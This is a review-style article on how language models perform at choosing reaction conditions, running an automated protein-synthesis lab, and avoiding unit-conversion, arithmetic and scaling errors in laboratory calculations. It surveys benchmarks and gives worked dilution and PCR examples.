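With the real names in the prompt, GPT-5.4 chose X-Phos in 63.3% of its selections and CgMe-PPh in 5.6%. With the alias prompt, CgMe-PPh rose to 22.3%. With the blind prompt, it reached 48.5% and X-Phos fell to 12.3%. GPT-5.4 chose the best ligand, CgMe-PPh, much more often when the prompt did not reveal that the task was chemistry. CgMe-PPh appeared in its written reasoning as a high-risk unknown, and sometimes as a valuable one to explore, but GPT-5.4 still usually chose another ligand. Qwen3.5 showed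 a similar pattern, while the other three models did not.

Something similar happened with amounts in the metal-catalyst dataset, where the model chooses mixtures of up to four metals in steps of 10%. All five models tended to start with simple two-metal mixtures, which made up roughly 18–25% of their selections but would make up only 6% of random ones. Akke and colleagues note that starting this way would probably be good advice for a person too, but the best mixtures in this dataset mostly contain four metals.

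### How models respond to new results

Akke and colleagues found signs that models overreact to experimental results, even when they have strong prior beliefs. They had another language model read each model's reasoning and estimate how likely that model thought each option was to be part of the best combination. A rational forecaster who expects the next experiment to raise an estimate should raise it now, so the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. The models' revisions were predictable, because the options they favoured most tended to lose support in the next round. For example, a model might abandon 105 °C after one poor yield at that temperature, even if the solvent caused it.

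The models also stayed close to what they had already tried. Their reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but how strongly they stated this intention had almost no relation to how new their choices were. Telling them to consider the whole range of options made little difference. The model explored more when it could learn from past results only through a statistical tool, but its scores did not reliably improve.

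MacKnight and colleagues, by contrast, describe language models as more exploratory than Bayesian optimisation. The two findings may be compatible, because the 2025 study measured how evenly a method used all the options over a whole campaign, while the 2026 study measured how much each new combination differed from the nearest one already tested. A model that changes one ingredient at a time could eventually use every option without ever moving far from a previous experiment.

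### Choosing from a menu or proposing a number

In all of these simulated tests, the model chooses from a list of options. The palladium dataset, for example, offers temperatures of 90, 105 and 120 °C and concentrations of 0.057, 0.100 and 0.153. The prompt gives no unit for the concentrations, and the model doesn't need one to choose. It also can't make an order-of-magnitude error unless the list contains one. These tests therefore provide little evidence of whether a model would have proposed a reasonable temperature or concentration unaided. MacKnight and colleagues' datasets had no freely adjustable numbers, and only the reductive amination dataset included amounts, as a few fixed levels of equivalents and concentration. MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation for parameters that can take any value in a range.

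*RxnOptBench* (2026) also uses menus, but takes them from chemists' published tables of the conditions they had tried for a new reaction. Its 4,773 questions come from 552 tables in 232 papers published in 2025. Some questions come in two versions, one without results and one with two to five earlier experiments and their yields, none of them the best. The model chooses only once, so this tests a single turn of the loop. The earlier results helped measurably, but the task remained difficult.

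The scores without earlier results show how much room there is for improvement. Claude Opus 4.7 did best at picking a complete set of conditions, with 36.8% correct, compared with 17.8% for random choice. When only one parameter varied, it scored 48.6%, compared with 36.5% for random choice. On the 104 questions about temperature alone, the best of the 12 models scored 52.9%, GPT-5.5 scored 50.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.2%. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

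In a third format, the model chooses a value for each parameter separately. One question offers 35 or 40 °C, 12 or 24 hours, and two solvents, DMF and DMSO. The chemists had reported only four of the eight possible combinations. The best of these was 35 °C for 24 hours in DMSO, with an 80% yield. Three models chose 40 °C for 24 hours in DMF, which counted as a miss even though nobody had measured its yield. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an unmeasured combination on 278 of 552 such questions. GPT-5.5 had the highest score in this format, 16.1%, compared with 5.9% for random choice. As with BioProBench, the score probably understates how often the model's choices would work.

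### Could the models have seen the answers?

As with the ceramic recipes, the models may have seen these published datasets in training. The two datasets on which language models won most clearly in 2025 come from papers published in 2018 and 2023. MacKnight and colleagues point out that the models also did well on a recent dataset of amide couplings, which they consider unlikely to be in the training data. This is somewhat reassuring, but the dataset's preprint number dates from 2024, before several of the tested models came out, and the reaction is very well studied.

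The alias prompt gives a more direct check for memorisation. Akke and colleagues originally had an eighth dataset, of 192 perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells. When given the real names, every model put one of the three best candidates in its first batch, before seeing any results. This stopped when the researchers hid the names. They concluded that the models had memorised the answers, so they dropped the dataset from the main results. On the other seven datasets, real names and aliases often gave similar scores, which suggests that memorisation was not a major factor. *RxnOptBench* relies on recent papers instead, but acknowledges that some of the 2026 models it tested may have trained on them.

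### Letting a model set amounts in a real laboratory

New experiments largely avoid this problem, and they let the model propose amounts rather than pick from a short list. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target pattern of light absorption. Software chose every mixture in six campaigns of 48 rounds each. A language model reached the targets in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation. This counts somewhat against the advice to use Bayesian optimisation for continuous parameters, but there were only six campaigns and the task is unusually predictable. The absorptions of different dyes usually add up, so a model can calculate much of the answer.

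A much larger experiment was on cell-free protein synthesis, in which the contents of broken-up bacteria make a protein in a tube from added DNA. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* that it had cut production cost by 40% with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues give the details in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 set the amounts of salts, buffers, sugars and other reagents, and Ginkgo's robots made and measured the mixtures on plates with 384 wells. The aim was the lowest cost per gram of a fluorescent test protein.

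| Step | Plates | What was new | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 started with no results or example recipes | starting point |
| 1 | 32 | results from Step 0 | lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 64 | more results and extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested | lower cost, higher yield |
| 3 | 48 | better DNA and cell extract, web access, analysis tools, and the paper with the previous best recipe | large improvement in both |
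| 4 | 62 | more results, otherwise a similar approach | further improvement in both |
| 5 | 128 | more results, and a rubric for selecting designs | similar cost, higher yield |

Steps 1 and 4 are the best evidence that GPT-5 learned from results, because little else changed. Step 1 used far fewer plates than Step 0, so its lower cost did not come from having more attempts. The big jump in Step 3 is much harder to interpret because many things changed at once. The experiment had no parallel run in which Bayesian optimisation or a human expert used the same number of plates, so it cannot show that GPT-5 chose better than either would have.

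The data showed tolerances that GPT-5 could not have reliably known in advance. In Step 5, for example, mixtures with 5 to 10 mM potassium phosphate gave good yields, while those above 25 mM gave almost no protein.

The 40% fall in cost per gram came from both a less expensive reaction and a higher yield. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous best recipe, and yielded 3.04 g per litre, compared with 2.39. A litre of reaction therefore cost about $1,280, down from $1,676. Reagents account for only around $65 of that $390 saving. The rest came from using less cell extract and DNA, but the methods section gives fixed amounts of both for all reactions, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them. GPT-5 probably contributed mostly by raising the yield, which the better DNA and extract also helped to raise. The researchers took the older recipe's yield from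 the original paper instead of measuring it themselves, so part of the difference in yield may be due to the laboratory.

### Screening out impossible designs

Models can propose amounts that are impossible to use. Each reaction had a volume of 20 µL, of which 2 µL was a standard buffer, 2 µL DNA and 5 µL cell extract, leaving 11 µL for everything GPT-5 could vary. Before a plate went to the robots, validation software checked its layout, controls and number of repeats, whether the reagents were available, and whether each volume was within the permitted range. Some designs failed these checks, so Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 generate twice as many as they needed.

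After running 480 plates, the team found fundamental flaws in two. This 0.4% rate is a weak measure of how often GPT-5 made mistakes, because it leaves out every design that the software rejected. In one of the flawed plates, GPT-5 had changed the volume of the standard buffer to make room for other ingredients, which brought the total above 20 µL. The team then added a check for this.

The other plate failed because GPT-5 had written code that converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so 500 nL became 0.0005 µL instead of 0.5 µL. Every well ended up with glucose and ribose as its only added reagents, and none produced any protein. The validation software had approved the plate, presumably because the robots were able to dispense the two sugars.

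## Where do arithmetic and unit-conversion mistakes appear?

GPT-5's faulty conversion from nanolitres to microlitres was a unit error. Models can also get derived values wrong by using the wrong formula or inputs (a set-up error), by making an arithmetic slip, such as a wrong sum, or by using a wrong result in later steps (a carried-forward error). These errors need different remedies. For example, a calculator prevents arithmetic slips but doesn't correct a wrong molar mass.

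### One volume and several ways to get it wrong

Take the protein from the dye example, with a molar mass of 50,000 g/mol, which biochemists usually write as 50 kDa (kilodaltons). The stock is at 1 mg/mL, or 20 µM, and a scientist needs 200 µL at 500 nM. The two concentrations have to be in the same unit, so 500 nM becomes 0.5 µM. The volume of stock is then

V₁ = C₂V₂/C₁ = 0.5 µM × 200 µL / 20 µM = 5 µL

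and the other 195 µL is buffer. The table shows what happens after some typical mistakes.

| Mistake | Example | Stock to add | Protein in the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 µL | 500 nM |
| Set-up error | uses 66 kDa, the molar mass of albumin, a common laboratory protein | 6.6 µL | 660 nM |
| Arithmetic slip | divides 100 by 20 and gets 4 | 4 µL | 400 nM |
| Unit error | reads 500 nM as 500 µM | 5,000 µL | impossible |
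| Unit error | converts 500 nM to 0.05 µM, which is 50 nM | 0.5 µL | 50 nM |
| Error carried forward | has already calculated the stock as 2 µM | 50 µL | 5 µM |

Only the 5,000 µL is obviously wrong, because the tube is supposed to contain 200 µL in total and a 20 µM stock can't be diluted to 500 µM. The 0.5 µL is a tenth of the right volume, but it looks plausible because many pipettes can measure it and the PCR recipe above uses 0.5 µL of enzyme. A scientist who used it would get a weak signal, or none, and might well conclude that the protein was inactive.

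Whether a mistake shows up depends on how much more concentrated the stock is than the target. The stock's share of the final volume is V₁/V₂ = C₂/C₁, which can't be more than 1. In this example it is 1/40, so an error that makes the target too high gives an impossible volume only if it is more than 40-fold. A tenfold error gives 50 µL, which still fits in the tube.

A mistake that makes the target too low never breaks this rule, though the volume may become too small to measure. For example, misreading 500 nM as 500 pM gives a volume of 0.005 µL, far below what a hand pipette can deliver. A competent scientist or model would then dilute the stock 200-fold to 100 nM and add 1 µL of that. The procedure would look reasonable even though the protein would be a thousand times too dilute.

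The wrong stock concentration in the last row can cause errors in more than one step. A scientist who believes that the 20 µM stock is 2 µM will add ten times too much protein to the assay. If the same scientist labels 1 mL of the stock with ten equivalents of dye, the calculation will give 20 nmol of dye, which is only one equivalent, instead of 200 nmol. Neither the volume of protein nor the volume of dye looks odd.

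### How often are chemistry calculations wrong?

*QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 350 chemistry problems with numerical answers, mostly from textbooks and earlier benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average of 46.8% over seven branches of chemistry. Models scored lowest in analytical chemistry, which covers titrations and similar measurements and is probably the branch closest to preparing solutions. The average score there was 25.3%, compared with 51.1% in inorganic chemistry, and the best model, GPT-oss-120B, solved 10 of the 25 problems (40%).

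These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. QCBench is more useful for showing that knowing chemistry and calculating in chemistry are different skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came third on ChemBench, a broader chemistry test, with 62%, but 19th on QCBench with 27%.

When Xie and colleagues widened the margin for a correct answer, o3's score rose from just over 42% to more than 80%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from about 17% to about 43%. This suggests that many of the wrong answers were roughly the right size, although a wide enough margin will also accept real mistakes, such as the 6.6 µL in the table above.

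For one problem with the answer 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷, Gemma 3 27B gave 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴, which is about a thousand times too large. The digits are almost right, so the model probably did most of the calculation correctly. The error may have come from converting between grams and kilograms, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

Newer models do much better at calculating molar masses, which scientists need whenever they weigh out a reagent. In ChemAbacus, another part of onepot-Bench 0, Wang and colleagues asked 13 models without tools for the molecular weights of 100 molecules. Molecular weight is numerically equal to molar mass in grams per mole.

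The question gives the molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes its atoms and bonds. Tris, the buffer ingredient, can be written as OCC(N)(CO)CO. The string leaves out the hydrogen atoms, so a model has to work out that there are 11 of them. It then multiplies the number of atoms of each element by the atomic mass and adds up the results:

4 × 12.011 + 11 × 1.008 + 14.007 + 3 × 15.999 = 121.14

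The molecules in the test were often much larger than Tris, and some were deliberately difficult. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers at each level of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 93 | 98 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95 | 97 | 100 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got fewer than a quarter right, while Claude Opus 5 at high effort got all of them. Answers within 1% counted as correct. For Tris, an answer that left out one hydrogen would still pass, but one that left out a carbon would not. For a molecule above about 1,200 g/mol, an answer that left out a carbon would pass too. This hardly matters in practice, because few experiments are sensitive to a 1% error in a weighed amount.

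More reasoning helped here, unlike on SynthBench. A long sum can be broken into short steps, and a model that writes out more of them is less likely to leave out an atom. Over all the ChemAbacus questions, GPT-5.5 cost about 3 cents per question at low effort and 21 cents at high effort.

Some models did worse on polar surface area, a property used in drug design that is also a sum of contributions from parts of the molecule. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort got 99% of the molecular weights right but only 86% of the surface areas, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 91% to 64%. Wang and colleagues suspect weak arithmetic, because the gap between calculation-heavy and other questions tends to close with more effort. But recall may also be part of the problem, because the contributions to surface area are much less familiar than atomic masses, which are in chemistry textbooks. If a model recalls one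 of these contributions incorrectly but adds everything up correctly, it has made a set-up error.

### When the arithmetic is right and the answer is still wrong

Neither benchmark sorts the wrong answers by cause. Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for an older generation of models in *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*. They wrote 13 simple and nine harder problems about heat, work and gases, and gave each problem to each model three times. Experts gave half a point for each correct step and recorded the reason for each half point lost.

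The table shows results for GPT-4o, which could run Python code, and Mistral's le Chat, which could not. It leaves out two smaller categories, wrong signs and rambling answers.

| Model and problems | Half points lost | Wrong assumptions | Wrong equations | Lost context | Numerical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple | 40 | 21 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| le Chat, simple | 88 | 15 | 14 | 8 | 47 |
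| GPT-4o, harder | 264 | 71 | 27 | 156 | 1 |
| le Chat, harder | 278 | 109 | 50 | 87 | 31 |

On the simple problems, le Chat lost more than half of its points through numerical errors. GPT-4o lost few points that way, and on the harder problems only half a point out of 264. It lost nearly all the rest by making assumptions that did not fit the problem, choosing the wrong equations or losing track of the situation. Some mistakes fit more than one category, and Loubet and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact counts, but the overall pattern is too strong to be explained by how the mistakes were categorized.

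Such an error arose in one of the simple problems, which describes a change in a gas with no heat flowing in or out but does not say that the process is reversible, an idealisation without losses such as friction. All five models assumed that it was reversible in all three attempts, so they used a formula that did not apply. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that came out during the study, could find the right approach but not reliably, scoring 0.5, 4.5 and 3 out of 4.5 on the same problem.

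Preparing a solution involves similar hidden assumptions. Suppose a scientist asks how much magnesium chloride to weigh out for 100 mL of a 1 M stock. The answer depends on the form of the salt. The dry salt has a molar mass of 95.2 g/mol, so the stock needs 9.52 g. Laboratories usually keep the hexahydrate, which has six water molecules for each magnesium and a molar mass of 203.3 g/mol, so the stock needs 20.3 g. Weighing out 9.52 g of the hexahydrate gives a 0.47 M stock, and every PCR made with it will be short of magnesium.

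A model can correctly calculate the molar masses of both forms of a compound and still give the wrong one. ChemAbacus would not detect this weakness because each question specifies the exact molecule. The best a model can do is ask which form is in the bottle or give the amount for both.

### The same quantity in a different unit

Unit errors are easier to study, because researchers can change the unit in a question and nothing else. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) rewrote the numbers in 3,600 short word problems without changing their value, for example 0.5 as 1/2, 8,230 as 8.23 × 10³, 25% as 0.25, 12 as "twelve", or 2 m as 200 cm. The originals and rewritten versions made 8,600 prompts in total. When the unit changed, the question still asked for the answer in the original unit, so the model had to convert.

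The study tested five open systems, which anyone can download and run: one version of Qwen3.5-4B, two of Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. All are small or use only a small part of their network for each token, and they ran with reasoning switched off or set to low. On the original problems, they got between 96.9% and 99.6% right. (The scores here count correct answers in scientific notation that the scoring program had at first rejected.)

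Changing the unit made almost no difference to the Qwen models, whose accuracy stayed above 99%, and GPT-OSS-20B still got 97.1% correct. But Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% on the problems in their original units to 69.9% on the same problems with the unit changed. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of ten, 70 by a hundred and 99 by a thousand.

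In one problem, Mistral had to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 cm long. It correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but didn't divide by 100 to convert to metres, so it answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

Mistral could convert units, since it got 98% of the problems about adding volumes right after the change, but it got only 61% of those about fractions of a container and 44% of those about repeated lengths. It may have answered too briefly to include the conversion. Half of its answers to the unit problems were 11 tokens or shorter, while the Qwen models typically wrote between 168 and 205 tokens. Atta-Duncan cautions that the transcripts do not show what happened inside the model, and the study did not test whether longer answers would have fixed the problem.

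Qwen3.5-4B has far fewer parameters than Mistral Small 4 but hardly ever made the mistake, so not all small models have this weakness. That makes the problem harder to anticipate, because a user who sees a model get 98% of the problems right in one unit has no reason to expect 70% in another.

One possible safeguard is to ask the same question in several forms and compare the answers. Atta-Duncan tried this on 120 of the problems, with three forms of each. When all three answers agreed, they were always right. They disagreed in 122 of 1,200 trials, but the method's final answer was still correct in 121 of those, so nearly all the disagreements were false alarms. Rewording the question without changing the numbers caused only 15 disagreements and worked just as well, although both methods had very few errors to find.

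### Do current models still make unit errors?

They do, at least when they answer without much reasoning. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?*, tested seven models in September and October 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one task, the models had to calculate how much carbon a layer of soil contains, using an equation in the prompt:

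S = C × BD × d × (1 − CF) × 0.1

S is the carbon in tonnes per hectare, C is the carbon content in grams per kilogram, BD is the soil density in grams per cubic centimetre, d is the layer thickness in centimetres, and CF is the fraction of the mass that is stones. With 20 g/kg of carbon, a density of 1.3 g/cm³, a 10 cm layer and no stones, S is 26 tonnes per hectare.

The 0.1 at the end is a unit conversion that is only right for these units. If the question gives the thickness as 100 mm, a model that puts 100 into the equation gets 260 tonnes, ten times too much.

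The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without stones. They presented each scenario both in the equation's own units and with one quantity in a different unit. Each model answered every version 20 times, and answers within 2% counted as correct. Six of the seven models were almost always right when there were no stones and every quantity was in the equation's own units. Changing one unit lowered their accuracy.

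Even recent models can make unit errors in a calculation with only a few numbers. However, the models had no tools, reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, and the task called for a direct answer. The results therefore apply more to a quick chatbot reply than to a model that works through a problem at length. On ChemAbacus, more reasoning effort removed most of the remaining errors in molecular weight. It might well do the same here, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

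Laboratory formulas often hide a conversion in the same way. A common one for weighing out a reagent is

mass (g) = concentration (M) × volume (mL) × molar mass (g/mol) / 1,000

For the 150 mM sodium chloride in the earlier buffer, entering 0.15 gives the correct 4.38 g, but entering 150 gives 4,380 g, which is obviously too much for half a litre. But for a reagent needed in microgram amounts, the same thousandfold error gives milligrams, which are easy to weigh and may look normal.

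### Can models tell which quantity is larger?

A dilution is impossible if the target is stronger than the stock. To detect this when the two concentrations are in different units, a model has to account for both the numbers and the units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied how models make such comparisons in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, using questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

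The comparison can be written as a sum of two parts, one for the numbers and one for the units:

log(110/1.2) + log(1 cm/1 m) = 1.96 − 2.00 = −0.04

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first part is positive because 110 is the larger number, and the second is negative because a centimetre is the smaller unit. The total is slightly negative, so 1.2 m is longer. A model that converts both lengths to metres would have no difficulty comparing 1.10 with 1.20.

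The models in the study, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did not seem to work that way. They were very accurate when the two quantities were far apart, but much less accurate when they were close. For pairs of metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference in length explained only 2% of the variation in which answer Qwen3-4B preferred. Two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76%.

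The researchers also tested whether these cues affect the answers or are only correlated with them. They located the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and replaced them with activity from other questions. The answers shifted largely as expected from the two cues, but less reliably when the researchers instead replaced the activity corresponding to the converted lengths. This is good evidence that the models rely on rules of thumb rather than an exact conversion.

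This is less worrying for laboratory work than it may sound. Comparing 20 µM with 500 nM gives log(20/500) + log(1 µM/1 nM) = −1.40 + 3.00 = 1.60, so the first concentration is about 40 times the second. Rules of thumb work well for differences this large, so they should be good enough to spot many order-of-magnitude errors. They are more likely to fail on a pair such as 950 nM and 1.1 µM, where a mix-up usually does little harm. But Sasaki and colleagues studied only lengths and masses, and they did not test reasoning models or problems with several steps.

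### Mistakes that spread to later steps

A laboratory calculation usually has several steps, and a model may or may not correct a mistake it made in an earlier step. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested this with school maths problems. They altered the beginning of a worked solution and had each of 13 models finish it, using 100 problems for each type of change.

One type of error was a wrong result in a calculation. In a problem about buttons, for example, the altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash, given a wrong figure in another problem, called it a typo and recalculated. On average, accuracy fell from 96% to 78%.

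The other relevant type was a change of unit, which lowered accuracy from 95% to 86%. The altered step was still true. For example, the solution might give 14,400 seconds of jogging instead of 240 minutes. A model only had to keep track of the unit and convert it back. In one problem whose answer was in minutes, GPT-4o-mini continued in seconds and ended up with 9,600 seconds.

The true effect of the unit changes is probably smaller than these scores suggest. Aravindan and Kejriwal point out that many of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer. For a question about duration, a correct answer in seconds may be marked wrong because the answer key is in minutes.

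Smaller or older models accounted for most of the losses. Ministral 3B lost 58 points after a wrong sum and 33 after a unit change, while GPT-4o-mini lost 25 and 20, respectively. Eight of the 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost at most 8 points in either case. With 100 problems, some of those smaller losses could be due to chance.

School problems have few steps, so an error affects little else, but in longer projects it can go unnoticed for a long time. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) documents errors that language models made while helping to build physics simulations. In one project, a GPT model set the speed of a gas entering a tube to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s. Like the 0.5 µL of protein, 14.6 m/s is believable, and the error was found only 13 prompts later. In another project, a Claude model took the molar mass of carbon as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012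 kg/mol, which made a later calculation wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

A conversion can also happen twice or not at all when two programs share a task. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads values from graphs in physics papers and other software converts them to a standard form. One graph showed the square of the quantity the researchers needed. Sometimes both the model and the software took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either way, the result was off by about eight orders of magnitude, even though the model had read the graph correctly. The developers solved this by having the model report exactly what the graph showed and leaving the conversion to the software. They also added a check that each value was a plausible size.

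The same mistake can easily happen with a dilution factor. Suppose a scientist dilutes a protein stock tenfold to measure it, gets 0.1 mg/mL and records the stock as 1 mg/mL. If the notes also include "measured at tenfold dilution", a model might multiply by ten again, calculate a stock concentration of 10 mg/mL (200 µM) and recommend adding 0.5 µL instead of 5 µL. A plausibility check would be little help, because 10 mg/mL is an ordinary concentration for a protein stock.

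### How much of this applies to laboratory calculations?

No published test of current frontier models seems to specifically cover dilution, molarity or stoichiometry (the calculation of how much of each substance a reaction needs). The closest substitutes are the molecular weights in ChemAbacus and the soil calculations, but neither involves choosing a stock solution, planning a dilution series or working out equivalents.

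At medium or high effort, the best models calculate the molecular weight of a large molecule correctly 97% to 100% of the time. That takes more arithmetic than C₁V₁ = C₂V₂, so they should rarely make a mistake in a single dilution if they write out the steps. The soil results suggest that quick answers with mixed units are riskier, and laboratory recipes often mix units. A typical recipe might have a stock in mg/mL, a target in nM and a volume in µL.

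Even a low error rate per calculation can add up over a procedure. If a procedure has 30 derived values and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. This assumes independent errors, but errors are often correlated. One wrong stock concentration can make ten volumes wrong, and a model that gets one conversion right will probably get the next similar one right too. Even so, a model that scores 99% on single questions may produce error-free procedures less than 99% of the time.

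Nearly all the test questions also contain the information needed for the answer, apart from constants such as atomic masses. In the laboratory, the user may forget to mention that the salt is a hydrate or that the solution will later be mixed with an equal volume of something else. Benchmarks with complete questions therefore probably understate how often models make set-up errors.

However, a laboratory's physical limits can reveal a mistake. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), a model planned experiments with dyes on a pipetting robot. The robot's troughs held 15.7 mL, and the plan called for 12 mL in each. This left room to dilute a dye by a factor of only about 1.3, too little to correct for the uncertainty in the stock concentrations. The model identified this problem before the run and planned to measure each dye first, then remove some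 of the liquid before diluting it.

When the robot made a serial dilution in the same run, the concentrations of neighbouring steps were off by 15% to 20%. An arithmetic slip of 1% or 2% would have made no noticeable difference to those dyes, though it is enough to fail a question in some of these tests. A tenfold unit error would have been far larger than any pipetting error.

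## Do the numbers stay consistent when a model adapts or scales a procedure?

Scientists usually start from an existing procedure and change it. They adjust it to a different instrument, replace reagents with ones already on the shelf, and tune the incubation times and concentrations, according to *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* by Singhal, a co-founder of Benchling, which makes software for biology labs. The numbers in a procedure depend on one another, so a model can make the requested change correctly and still spoil the procedure by leaving the other numbers unchanged.

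### One change in a PCR recipe

A 25 µL PCR with 0.5 µL of a 10 µM primer stock has a primer concentration of

0.5 µL × 10 µM / 25 µL = 0.2 µM

Suppose a scientist wants more product and asks for a 50 µL reaction. The model should double every volume. If it just adds 25 µL of water, the primer concentration falls to 0.1 µM. That is still within the 0.05 to 1 µM that New England Biolabs allows, so the primer alone might not cause a failure. But the nucleotides, enzyme and buffer are also at half strength, and the buffer usually supplies the magnesium that the enzyme needs.

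Doubling the reaction volume should double the amount of each reagent but leave the concentrations, the annealing temperature and the number of cycles the same. The extension time depends on the length of the DNA being copied, and a common rule for Taq is about a minute per 1,000 bases. Switching from a 1,000-base target to a 3,000-base one therefore requires a longer extension step, even if every volume stays the same.

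Scaling the original 25 µL recipe to 20 reactions with 10% extra gives a multiplier of 20 × 1.1 = 22, so the shared mix needs 22 × 0.5 = 11 µL of each primer. The recipe below uses typical stocks and again leaves the template out of the shared mix.

| Ingredient | One 25 µL reaction (µL) | Shared mix for 20 reactions (µL) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer, ten times final strength | 2.5 | 55 |
| Nucleotides, 10 mM each | 0.5 | 11 |
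| First primer, 10 µM | 0.5 | 11 |
| Second primer, 10 µM | 0.5 | 11 |
| Enzyme, 5 units/µL | 0.125 | 2.75 |
| Water | 19.875 | 437.25 |
| Total without template | 24 | 528 |
| Template | 1 | added to each tube |

Several totals have to agree:

one tube: 24 µL of mix + 1 µL of template = 25 µL

shared mix: 22 × 24 µL = 528 µL

mix used: 20 × 24 µL = 480 µL, which leaves 48 µL, the 10% extra

primer in each tube: (11 µL × 10 µM / 528 µL) × 24/25 = 0.2 µM

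These checks catch some mistakes better than others. If a model multiplies the primers by 20 and everything else by 22, the mix has 10 µL of each primer and a total of 526 µL. Nobody would notice the missing 2 µL in the tube, but the primer concentration is 9% too low. The mix can also run short if the number of tubes changes late in the planning. If the scientist adds three controls, the 23 tubes need 552 µL, but the planned 528 µL fills only 22.

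Scaling one ingredient can change the concentration of another even when the volumes still add up. In the earlier protein example, 5 µL of a 20 µM stock in 200 µL gave 500 nM. If the stock also contains 500 mM sodium chloride, it adds 12.5 mM of salt to the tube. If the scientist then asks for ten times as much protein, the correct volumes are 50 µL of stock and 150 µL of buffer, which still total 200 µL. But the stock now adds 125 mM of salt, which could change how the protein behaves. The control tube without protein needs the same extra salt, or the comparison will be unfair. A model can only anticipate this if it keeps track of everything in the stock.

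### Changes that scientists really made

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a test from Benchling, uses changes that scientists made to published protocols on the company's platform for their own experiments. The team compared the published and modified versions and turned the differences into questions, written in the style of a scientist asking a chatbot for help. Each question has a rubric that covers the change and its consequences for later steps.

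At least two reviewers checked each task. All reviewers had a PhD in a relevant field and three or more years of experience as scientists. The final set has 149 tasks from 96 protocols. The largest field is protein purification and analysis (32 tasks), followed by cell culture (27) and molecular biology and cloning (26).

The model receives the question and the published protocol, can search the web, and gives a single answer with its reasons. The grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, scores each criterion separately as 0, 1 or 2. If criterion i has weight wᵢ and score sᵢ, the overall score is

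score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (2w₁ + 2w₂ + …)

For example, an invented rubric for the 50 µL reaction might give a weight of 3 to doubling the primer, 3 to doubling the other ingredients, 2 to keeping the temperatures, and 2 to recording the change. An answer that does everything except double the primer gets 70%. An answer that has the right volumes and temperatures but doesn't record the change gets 80%. The scores differ by only ten percentage points, even though only the first answer would give the wrong reaction.

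Each of the nine models answered every question ten times at its highest reasoning setting. The table shows the average score and the average of the best score among the ten attempts.

| Model | Average attempt (%) | Best of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3 | 52.7 |
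| Inkling | 39.4 | 54.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9 | 53.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1 | 47.6 |

Claude Opus 5 is clearly ahead, but its average answer still misses about 40% of the available credit. A few of the lower scores partly reflect bad formatting or refusals, which counted as zero, rather than a lack of laboratory knowledge. GLM 5.2 formatted its answers badly in 12% of attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7%. Without those attempts, GLM 5.2 would have averaged about 42% and Gemini 3.6 Flash about 37%.

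The tasks are also harder than everyday work, because Sivakumar and colleagues selected them for difficulty. They did not have scientists answer the questions, so there is no human score for comparison. The model had only one turn, which ruled out clarifying questions about which instrument or stock the scientist had.

### What ten attempts add

Claude Opus 5's best answer out of ten scored 16 points higher than its average answer. That is 39.5% of the credit that it was missing:

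(75.3 − 59.2) / (100 − 59.2) = 0.395

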